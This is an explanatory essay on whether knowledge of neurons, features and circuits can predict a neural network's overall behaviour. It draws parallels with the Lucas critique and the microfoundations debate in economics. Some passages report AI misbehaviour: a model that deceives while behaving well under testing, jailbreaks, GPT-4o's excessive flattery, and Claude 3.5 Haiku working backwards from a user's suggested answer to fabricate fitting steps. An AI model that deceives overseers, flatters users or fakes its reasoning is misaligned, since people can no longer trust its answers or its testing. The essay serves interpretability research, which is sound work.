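# Can understanding neurons and circuits predict how a whole neural network behaves?

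## What is being predicted, and why economics is a useful comparison

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. An automatic training procedure adjusts these numbers until the program performs well, so no programmer writes the rules it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such programs by finding out what their internal components do and how they work together. Much of its vocabulary dates from 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that the connections between a network's neurons contain meaningful algorithms. The field has since turned mainly to large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

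Interpretability researchers usually study one component or a small group of components at a time. People who use or regulate a model mostly want to know how the whole model will behave, including in untested situations. Researchers disagree about how far knowledge of the components can predict the behaviour of the whole. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical aim. Economists have had a similar argument for decades about how far they can infer an economy's behaviour from what they know about people and firms.

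### How a neural network computes

The basic unit is the neuron, which in a computer is only a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, a neuron computes

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*),

where the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant and the result *a* is the neuron's activation. A common choice of *f* leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the activation is 0. The kink at zero looks like a detail, but without some such function a whole stack of neurons would collapse into one big weighted sum, and anyone could find the behaviour of the network by adding up the effects of its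 parts.

Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers therefore choose the training method, but not what the model learns from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens its survey of the field with this point.

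Language models use a design called the transformer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how information flows through it from input to output. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists enter the residual stream, a running record to which each layer adds its results, so that later layers can use them. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. It contains several attention heads working side by side, and each head calculates which earlier positions matter for the current one and copies information from them. An MLP layer consists of ordinary neurons like the one above and processes the information at each position separately. At the end, the model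 gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. To write a paragraph, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A component here is any part of a network that a researcher studies on its own. Neurons are a less natural starting point than they seem, because most are polysemantic, meaning that each becomes active for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

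Researchers therefore often take the feature as their component instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's activity that tracks some property of the input or output. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activity at any moment is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a feature is one particular mixture of those numbers. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Its first half (the encoder) converts the activity *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *s*, nearly all of them zero. The other half (the decoder) holds a direction *d* for each feature and rebuilds the original activity as a sum:

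*x* ≈ *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *sₙdₙ*.

Training favours accurate rebuilding and few active features. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and label it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, or when a picture shows it.

An autoencoder rebuilds a network's activity only approximately, and what it loses can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test by Gao and colleagues (2024), who replaced activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4 with a version rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. A researcher who knew all 16 million features would therefore still be missing something that the network uses.

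A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are weighted connections, and describes a circuit as a piece of that graph with a coherent job. The best-known case involves the induction head, which needs an attention head in an earlier layer to continue repeated text. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later comes to the word "Aunt" again. The earlier head has recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the word before it was "Aunt". The induction head matches the new "Aunt" with that record and copies "Sally" forward, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

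### Ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence about what a component does comes from two kinds of experiment. One is ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises the component and observes how the output changes. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, but many researchers prefer to use its average over a large set of texts, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and may be an unusual value.

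*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates ablation with an invented circuit. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer activates when it receives both words and raises the score of "Prize". If the neuron is set to zero, the model no longer predicts "Prize". Setting the head to zero has the same effect, because the neuron then receives only "Peace". The model still predicts "Prize" if any other component is set to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real circuits are much messier.

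Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a different run of the same model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the swap for every layer shows which layers carry that information. The swap changes only what differs between the prompts, whereas an ablation disturbs everything the component was carrying, including the fact that the sentence is in English.

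The direction of the swap affects what a researcher can conclude. Copying an activation from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs it. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the head is necessary, but restoring it alone does not bring back "Prize" if the word "Peace" is still missing.

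Networks can also compensate for damage. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little until another head stops working and then take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would have shown less than a third of the component's normal contribution. They also warn that a patching result supports claims only about the kind of prompts used in the experiment. This is a serious limit when the aim is to predict behavior on other prompts.

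### Six things that "predicting the whole" can mean

We can test whether knowledge of a model's components predicts its behaviour only if we specify what kind of prediction we mean. At least six kinds are in use, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

1. The output on one given input. Anyone with the weights can get this by running the model, which computes the score of every possible next token exactly. If the program then picks a token at random, the scores still fix the odds. Knowledge of components has nothing to add to the forecast, though it may explain why the output came out as it did.

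2. The average or frequency of a behaviour over many inputs, such as the share of medical questions that a model answers wrongly. The obvious method is to run the model on a sample and count. With 10,000 independent questions and a true error rate of 2%, the typical sampling error is only about 0.14 percentage points. This is an example of a behavioural baseline, a forecast from inputs and outputs alone, without a look inside. A forecast from the components has to be cheaper or more accurate than the baseline to be of practical use.

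3. The probability of a very rare output. Here counting breaks down, since an output with a probability of one in a billion turns up on average once in a billion runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pose the problem precisely: given a model *M* and a specified source of inputs *D*, estimate the probability that *M* produces a particular token *t* on an input drawn from *D*, even when random sampling would almost never find it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Such small numbers deserve attention because a widely used model runs an enormous number of times, and because a change in what users type can make a rare output much more common.

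4. Behaviour on new kinds of input. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the inputs on which developers trained the model or researchers studied it. A bigger sample of the old kind does not help much, because two models can agree on all of it and part ways elsewhere. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, produced this situation on purpose. They trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that several different rules solve perfectly, then used the models' attention patterns on familiar inputs to forecast which rule each would follow on unfamiliar ones. The forecasts succeeded, which shows that the thing is possible in small models.

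5. The response to an internal change or to further training. Ablation and patching test predictions of the first sort. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their diagram of the features involved ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If it was right, exchanging the Texas features for California features should change the answer to the capital of California, and the model did output "Sacramento". The example is one of their successes: by their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Further training changes the weights themselves, usually a great many at once. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence from Prakash and colleagues that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for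 a particular purpose, improves abilities mainly by strengthening circuits that already exist. If that holds widely, knowing today's circuits should help to forecast tomorrow's model.

6. Abilities that appear only in larger or longer-trained models. The difficulty is that the relevant components may not exist yet when someone has to make the forecast. Induction heads, for instance, form quite suddenly during training, and Sawant and Krejčí describe a sharp drop in the model's error as they do. A researcher who had examined every neuron shortly before would have had to recognise a circuit in the making. Many writers call such abilities emergent, a word with several meanings that have different consequences for prediction.

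Success at one of these kinds of prediction is weak evidence of success at the others. In small transformers, Li and colleagues found an attention pattern that helped predict whether a model would follow a rule on new inputs, but ablation showed that the pattern worked against the rule. A researcher who assumed that the pattern caused the model to follow the rule would have been wrong about the effect of removing it.

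### The same question about economies

Macroeconomists study aggregates, which are totals and averages for a whole economy, such as national income or the unemployment rate. Microeconomists study the choices of single households and firms. Going from descriptions of individuals to a description of the whole is called aggregation. Problems arise early in aggregation, even though a good theory of the household might seem enough to give a theory of total spending, which is the sum of what all households spend.

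In a hypothetical economy of two households, one spends 90p of every extra pound it receives and the other spends 40p. If their joint income rises by £100, total spending may rise by anything from £40 to £90, depending on how the money is divided. So even an economist who knows both of these simple rules exactly can't predict total spending from total income alone. The economist also needs to know how income is distributed and how that distribution will change.

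Early macroeconomic models mostly left out individual households and related economy-wide aggregates directly to one another. Critics asked for microfoundations, meaning a derivation of these relationships from the choices of individual people and firms. This demand grew stronger from the 1970s, and many economists met it with a shortcut called the representative agent, an imagined decision-maker whose choices stand in for those of the whole population. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that the shortcut appealed to economists because they wanted models in which prices settle at a single, stable equilibrium. A model with one standard textbook consumer has such an equilibrium, but the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem of the 1970s implies that a model with many such consumers may not. Assuming that the population behaves like one consumer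 avoids this problem.

Kirman thinks the drawbacks of this assumption far outweigh its benefits. One of his examples, from Kupiec and Sharpe, concerns margin requirements, which set how much of their own money investors must put down when they borrow to buy shares. One can construct a representative investor whose choices match the market's total before the rule changes. But the new rule affects only some investors, so afterwards the representative's choices no longer match the total. This is an economic example of the fifth kind of prediction above, where a summary of the parts that fits the whole perfectly may fail as soon as somebody intervenes.

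Economics is a useful comparison because both subjects deal with very large numbers of interacting parts whose collective behaviour nobody designed. Kirman starts from the observation that some order emerges even though millions of people pursue their own interests. Sharkey and colleagues start from the fact that humans design an AI system's training process but not its capabilities. These similarities don't show that a theorem about consumers holds for neurons. Each such transfer needs its own argument, and some of these transfers fail. One difference is that economists can agree that their individuals are people and firms, whereas interpretability researchers still have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

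The most obvious difference is that researchers can study a network much more thoroughly than economists can study an economy. An economist has to infer a household's preferences from purchases and surveys, and cannot rerun last year with one bank missing. Someone who has a network's files can read every weight, run the same input a thousand times, and delete a single neuron and put it back. It is as if an economist had a complete and exact record of how every person in the country would respond to any situation. So when researchers struggle to calculate how often a network will do something on a known range of inputs, the difficulty is in working out what billions of weights do in combination, not in missing information about the individual parts.

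## The case for building up from the parts

A forecaster who finds the parts of a system hard to combine can ignore them, record how the whole has behaved and assume the pattern will continue. From the 1950s, economists built large forecasting models by fitting equations to past data, and the models predicted the next few quarters well. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the American economist Robert Lucas, makes the best-known argument that such models could still badly mislead a government. Lucas praised their short-term record but argued that it was no evidence at all about what would happen under a new policy.

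### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958, A. W. Phillips reported that between 1861 and 1957, British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon built a similar link between unemployment and price inflation into their forecasting models. Simulations with these models implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

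The models had the general form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *θ*, *ε*ₜ),

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is government policy, *ε* is random shocks and *θ* is a set of fixed numbers. An economist estimated *θ* from past data, put a new policy in place of *x* and calculated the result. The method works only if *θ* stays the same when the policy changes, and Lucas thought it would not. The numbers in *θ* summarise decisions by people and firms. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and what it is sensible to expect depends on the policy. It follows that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

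To show this for the Phillips curve, Lucas imagined suppliers spread over many separate markets. (The model uses output in place of unemployment, which usually moves the opposite way.) Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. A high price may mean that demand has shifted towards that market, in which case it pays to produce more, or that all prices have gone up, in which case it doesn't. The supplier can't tell which, so it makes the best guess that past experience allows. Averaging over all the markets gives

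output − normal output = *β* × *k* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Here *β* measures how strongly suppliers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others. The weight *k* equals *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variability of prices between markets and *σ*² is the variability of the general price level around what people expected. When the general price level usually stays close to what people expected, *k* is close to 1 and suppliers attribute a high price mostly to conditions in their own market.

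Suppose that *β* × *k* is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then puts output 1% above normal, and a year of zero inflation puts it 1% below. An economist who plots many such years will find a dependable trade-off. Suppose the government then decides to hold inflation at 4% for good. Once people expect 4%, the formula gives 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, so output returns to normal and only the higher inflation remains. The slope of the trade-off can also change. If *σ*² and *τ*² start out equal, a policy that triples *σ*² reduces *k* from one half to one quarter, which halves the effect of a surprise of the same size.

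Lucas expected *β* to be fairly stable, because it depends on how well goods keep in storage and on people's willingness to work more today and less tomorrow. He also saw no reason for *τ*² to vary systematically with policy. An economist can work out the trade-off under a new policy from these two quantities, but not from the old trade-off alone. The main argument for microfoundations is that individuals' preferences and the available technology carry over to a new policy even when the statistical pattern they produce does not.

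The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' spending on equipment, assuming that firms think the credit is permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to bring projects forward. Lucas calculated that the effect of such a credit could be about seven times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate in an extreme case, and about four and a half times if the credit typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five.

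Historical evidence supports the critique, though not uniformly. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined more than a century of British data and nearly a century of American data. They found large shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all in 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and in the late 1960s, as the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the change in American monetary policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. A pattern in the aggregates can therefore outlast a change of policy by some years, and we cannot tell in advance from Lucas's argument which patterns will.

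Forecasting from knowledge of the parts also requires two things. First, people must understand the new policy. Lucas thought that probably no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Second, someone has to add up the parts, which takes one line of algebra in Lucas's example only because every supplier follows the same rule.

### From preferences to mechanisms

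Lucas wrote only about economies, but a similar argument applies to neural networks. A developer who has watched a model answer a million questions safely has found a pattern that holds for a certain range of inputs. That range changes when the model gets new users or tools, or when someone tries to trick it. The pattern may then fail, but the mechanism that produced it is still there to study.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical version of this argument. They compare someone who knows only a model's track record to someone consulting an oracle, whose only reason to believe the next answer is that earlier ones were right. Understanding the internal computation would give a better reason. They think an explanation should account for how the network generalises to data it has not seen, so they require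 it to match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. By this standard, a rule that reproduces the outputs through a different computation is no better than a Phillips curve fitted to inflation and unemployment data. However, their definition applies over a stated range of data, so even a perfect match at every layer on familiar inputs does not establish what happens on unfamiliar ones.

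The parallel with Lucas is imperfect. Lucas's suppliers behave differently under a new policy because their expectations change, but a trained network's weights stay fixed when its users change. An unusual input may activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle, but it doesn't change the weights. A complete account of the weights would therefore hold for every input, which gives the interpretability researcher an advantage over the economist. Further training is more like a change of policy, because it alters the mechanism itself. It may leave only the network's design and training goal unchanged, in which case a circuit is the wrong place to look for an equivalent of preferences and technology.

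Chris Olah and colleagues began the search for such mechanisms in networks that recognise images. One circuit they found recognises cars partly by checking for wheels underneath. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah says that curve detectors turned up in every vision model the researchers examined. If the same parts recur, knowledge of one network should help predict how the next behaves.

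Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the case to a general audience in 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that because nobody understands the internal mechanisms of AI systems, "we cannot meaningfully predict such behaviors", meaning harmful actions that the developers did not intend. The clearest example is deception, because a model that deceives people may also behave well whenever they test it. Amodei compares testing for deception by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, raise a related problem because testers can find them only by trying prompts. If developers could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

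Amodei's goal is a kind of MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's faults. He bet that the field would reach this goal within five to ten years, and Anthropic set itself the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But they were diagnosing an existing flaw, which is easier than predicting how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

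In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, replies to the field's critics. Some critics hold that the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. Potts answers that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a limited answer, since a deterministic system can still be too complicated to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also defend interpretability, call neural networks an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers know every part and still don't understand the system. Potts is more convincing on the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. The discovery of induction heads, for example, helped researchers design better versions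 of state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

On safety, Potts largely concedes that knowing a model's parts does not yet predict its behaviour better than testing the whole model does. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit responsible. Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the day when such tests begin to fail.

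### Tracing a model's steps with attribution graphs

The attribution graphs that Anthropic published in March 2025 are among the most detailed accounts of how a commercial language model produces its answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. Because the original neurons are so hard to interpret, the researchers first build a replacement model from parts that are easier to understand.

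The main ingredient is a cross-layer transcoder. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activity it is given, a transcoder imitates a calculation, starting from what goes into an MLP layer and trying to produce what comes out. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, the imitation is

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃,

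where *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ are the lists of feature strengths at the first three layers, and the *W*'s are tables of weights that turn them into contributions to layer 3. Training again favours accuracy and few active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features.

The researchers then replaced the MLP layers with the transcoder. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it had more than 80% confidence in its prediction. Since the replacement was too inaccurate for tracing individual answers, the researchers made a separate version for each prompt, which corrects the transcoder's errors and copies the original's attention patterns instead of recalculating them. The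 corrections force the output to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the steps in between are right.

With the attention patterns held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simply the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the less important points. This typically leaves about a tenth of the points and reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

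Lindsey and colleagues used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, and they influenced words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". The researchers had expected the model to settle on the rhyme only at the last word, and they arrived at this part of their account after the fact.

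They then tested it by changing the features inside the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit" instead, while the same kind of change at any other position had no effect on the last word. They also inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This was a forecast, because it applied what the researchers had learned from particular couplets to poems they had not analysed. Its scope is limited, though, because they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

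Arithmetic provided another test. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and works out the last digit along another. The second path includes a feature that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature at work in academic citations, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The feature did the same job in two very different settings, and forecasting from components depends on that kind of consistency.

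Finer predictions were less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the same sum, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The forecast closest to everyday use was tested without tampering with the model. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a calculation it could not actually do, along with an answer the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The graph showed the model working backwards from the user's answer to produce an intermediate step that would fit. If so, suggesting a different answer should change the model's working to match, and it consistently did. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, the graph showed no such dependence, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Someone without the graphs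 could have run the same test, but the graphs gave a reason to run it and showed what to expect in each case.

### How far the graphs support prediction

These case studies are successes that the researchers selected from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. The tests were also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried the change at different layers and kept the layer with the largest effect, and they checked mainly whether the result moved in the right direction. Their broader measurements are more informative. Across many pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked the effects perfectly. The replacement and the original responded similarly one layer after a change,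 but the differences grew with each layer, and predictions many layers ahead were much worse.

Copying the attention patterns causes a different problem. For the "Aunt Sally" passage, the graph shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the induction head's matching step, which one would need to know to predict what the model will do with other text.

Unusual prompts are even harder to analyze. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled capital and lower-case letters, and it refused. They could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the points in the graph for the scrambled words were corrections with no readable meaning. They attributed this to the prompt being so unlike typical text. The network's own weights are fixed, but Lucas's problem applies to the transcoder, which is a statistical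 imitation fitted to familiar text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the transcoder could be perfectly accurate on that text and still go wrong on other inputs.

A graph also describes only one prompt, but predicting behavior on new prompts requires connections that hold in general. Ameisen and colleagues can calculate the direct connections between features from the transcoder's weights. But millions of features share the same residual stream, and many strong connections have no effect in practice because they join features that are never active together. Filtering these out requires statistics on which features are active together in ordinary text, so the predictions again depend on familiar inputs. The approach worked much better for two-digit addition, where the researchers could go through all 10,000 possible sums. Anthropic has since released tools that let other researchers draw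 single-prompt graphs for open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained new transformers instead of trying to explain an existing one. Most of the weights in these models are zero, so each component has only a few connections. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on the project, compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022 that completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to" with the name "Anna". The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Gao reports that the new models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in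 a day.

To check a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values from across the training text, and the model could still do the task. This is strong evidence that the circuit is enough for the task, but it explains a behaviour they had already chosen rather than predicting a new one. Gao notes that randomly chosen neurons in these models are generally much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. The method also can't be scaled up to the most capable models, so Gao's nearer goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

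Gao aims at full understanding for much the same reason that Lucas distrusted fitted equations. If a safety method seems to work and nobody knows why, "you really have no idea when it might suddenly stop working". Future systems will probably differ a great deal from present ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to them. Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress, because the strictest tests they have devised give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but no existing explanation of a network passes these tests.

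One reader of Gao's essay objected that full understanding is probably out of reach, because a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a perfect answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. The reader had once hoped for good approximate arguments instead, but thought even these were hard to make in practice because components compensate for one another. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but considers the potential benefit worth the gamble. The approach assumes that humans can understand the important parts of what a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and say that interpretability could face insurmountable obstacles if it is false.

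Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with a correct explanation for each small range of inputs and none that covers them all. Attribution graphs are already local explanations like these. A developer could learn a great deal from a large collection of them about the prompts it covers, but to predict the model's behaviour on a new prompt, the developer would first have to know which explanations applied, if any.

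## The case for studying the whole directly

If explanations of single prompts never combine into a forecast of the network's behavior, a researcher can look for regularities in the whole system instead. Some economists have long preferred this approach. Alan Kirman thinks the order in an economy comes from dealings between people, so studying people one at a time will miss it. Paul Krugman and Robert Solow think the individuals in microfounded models are themselves invented, and no more credible than an equation about total spending.

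### Order that comes from interaction

Kirman wrote in 1992 that "there is simply no direct relation between individual and collective behavior." In standard economic models, people affect one another only through prices. Kirman wanted models in which they also trade directly, pass on information and copy each other, and in which each person deals with only a few others. In the financial models he cites, investors change their opinions after meeting or imitating other investors, and share prices move as the mix of opinions changes.

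An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows that two groups of almost identical people can behave very differently. A market has 100 investors. The first sells whatever happens, the second sells once one other person has sold, the third once two others have, and so on. Each sale triggers the next until everybody has sold. But if the second investor also waits for two sales, the first investor sells and nobody else does.

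Kirman still expects the whole to behave in a regular way. He suggests the equilibrium of such an economy would be the share of time it spends in each possible state. A forecaster might then know how often crashes happen without being able to predict when the next one will come. In an interview with Evonomics, he recalled an earlier, more discouraging finding that an economy may no longer have a single equilibrium once people influence their neighbours directly, like particles in a physicist's model of a magnet.

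This is an argument against studying the parts in isolation, and Kirman proposes modelling them together with their interactions. Someone who knew how all 100 investors react to one another could work out the result by following the chain of sales. The objection therefore applies more to labelling a neural network's features one at a time than to tracing its circuits, which are made of connections. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) starts from a similar complaint, that divide-and-conquer explanations fail to show how an AI system works as a whole, and recommends mechanistic interpretability as the solution.

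### In defence of plain aggregate models

In *How Complicated Does the Model Have to Be?*, Krugman (2000) defends small models that relate aggregates directly to one another. The best known, IS-LM, treats the economy as markets for goods, bonds and money. When a government borrows to spend, it sells bonds and buys goods, which raises both demand and the interest rate. A central bank expands the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. An economist can follow both policies through these markets on one diagram, without deriving anything from household choices.

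Krugman grants that the first, rough attempts at microfoundations were very successful. The idea that people come to expect persistent inflation led economists to predict that high inflation and high unemployment could occur together, as they later did in the 1970s. A similar idea, that people base their spending on long-run income, explained why the share of income saved rises in booms but stays constant over the very long run. The later, more elaborate versions, including Lucas's model of confused suppliers, added little predictive power. Krugman argues that recessions last too long for such confusion, and that a supplier could read about the recession in the *Financial Times*. He also describes an admired model of exchange rates with 76 equations. Its inventors gave no reason to think that it predicts the effects of monetary expansion better than an older model with three or four.

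In a March 2012 blog post, Krugman went further and wrote that maximising consumers are "just a metaphor", no truer than the aggregate relationships in IS-LM. The economist Noah Smith, who quoted the post in *Why bother with microfoundations* (2012), thought this was the real argument against microfoundations as macroeconomists then used them. Smith still saw the Phillips curve as a reason to be cautious about models made only of aggregates.

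In *The State of Macroeconomics* (2008), Solow is willing to assume that individuals do the best they can for themselves, but he denies that this gives any reason to think the whole economy acts like one such individual. His well-known model of economic growth used only relationships between aggregates that an economist could in principle observe, and he limited it to calm periods. He also complained that microfounded models faced tests so weak that scores of quite different models might pass them. Chari and Kehoe, whose work he was criticising, replied in *The Heterogeneous State of Modern Macroeconomics* (2008) that economists in their tradition use a wide variety of empirical methods.

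Neither Krugman nor Solow wanted economists to stop thinking about individuals. In *Dumb and Dumber in Macroeconomics*, Solow points out that the older aggregate models were full of informal microfoundations, because economists always supported a claim about total saving with a plausible story about savers. The dispute is over whether a forecasting model has to include that story.

Krugman's argument applies only partly to neural networks. A network's weights are exactly what the computer uses, not a metaphor. Features are more like his maximising consumers, because they come from a second network that only approximates the first. Such an approximation is not necessarily truer than a good statistical summary of the first network's behaviour.

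Bruegel's survey of the dispute, *Microfoundations in Macroeconomics* (2012), reports another reason for studying aggregates directly, from Simon Wren-Lewis. Several accounts of individual behaviour may lead to the same aggregate relationship, so an economist can use the relationship without knowing which account is right. Networks with different weights can likewise give the same outputs. But as the small transformers of Li and colleagues showed, such agreement may hold only over the range where somebody has checked it.

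The same limit applies to a comparison that Eisenberg sent to Krugman's blog and included in *Reduced Models, Sensitivity, and Inverse Problems* (2012). Engineers, he wrote, analyse an amplifier using its gain equation, which gives the output as a multiple of the input, rather than its circuit diagram. With a gain of 10, an input of 0.1 volts produces 1 volt. But an ordinary amplifier with a 12-volt supply can't turn 2 volts into 20, and to find where the equation stops working, an engineer has to look at how the amplifier is built.

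### Neural networks as complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give the fullest statement of this position for AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a modern AI model is a complex system, meaning one with huge numbers of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one of two similar parking spaces.

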